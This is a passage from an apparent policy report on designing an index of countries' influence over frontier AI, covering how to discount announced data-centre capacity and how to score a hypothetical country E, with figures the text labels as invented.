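|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 1 GW | 80% | 0.8 GW |
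| Permits and grid connection agreed | 2 GW | 40% | 0.8 GW |
| Announced only | 7 GW | 10% | 0.7 GW |
| **Total** | **10 GW** | | **2.3 GW** |

This method gives E 2.3% of the world's compute, compared with 10% if every announcement were counted. Since compute is one of the three equal parts of the hosted share, E's forward-looking hosted share would be about 0.8%. The chances in the table are invented. An index-maker should estimate them from the share of past projects at each stage that opened on time.

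Construction lags far behind announcements. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale plans in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 gigawatts, compared with about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the start of 2026. South Korea accounts for 4 gigawatts of those plans but had no major AI cluster known to be operating in June 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" programme in June 2025, but no construction had begun a year later.

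Countries' combined plans may also require more chips than manufacturers can make. Europe 2031 argues that building more data centres in Europe would probably not raise the world total, because chip-makers already work near full capacity. If countries' expected capacities add up to more than the forecast chip supply allows, the index-maker should reduce them all by the same proportion.

Even with these corrections, the forward-looking share should stay out of the main score. Otherwise, a government could have its country classed as a host state just by announcing a project, and a company considering three countries for one project could raise the share of all three. The forward-looking share is more useful as a warning. Once a country has a site under construction that could train or run a dangerous model, the index-maker should also assess the country on the questions for host states, while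 its government can still change the project's terms.

### A score for country E

The next table applies these questions to E, with invented figures.

| What E can affect | Size of its role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and manufacture | None | Not applicable |
| Chip transit | 5% of world trade in AI chips | 40 |
| Model evaluation | Tests 3 of 10 frontier models before release | 80 |
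| Incident response | Covers all AI services used in E | 60 |
| Rules for planned data centres | 2.3% of expected world compute | 70 |

E averages 62.5 over the four rows that apply. Scoring the missing chip industry as zero would reduce this to 50 and penalise E for something its government can't quickly change. But leaving out rows that don't apply could let a country with only one applicable row top the list by doing one easy thing well. Requiring at least three applicable rows for a rank would prevent this.

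Multiplying each score by the size of the country's role would be difficult, because shares of chip trade and numbers of models tested have no common scale. The makers should instead print the size of each role beside its score. This matters most for the Netherlands, where good scores for everything else could offset a poor score for export controls in the average, even though control over EUV machines is the country's largest influence on frontier AI.
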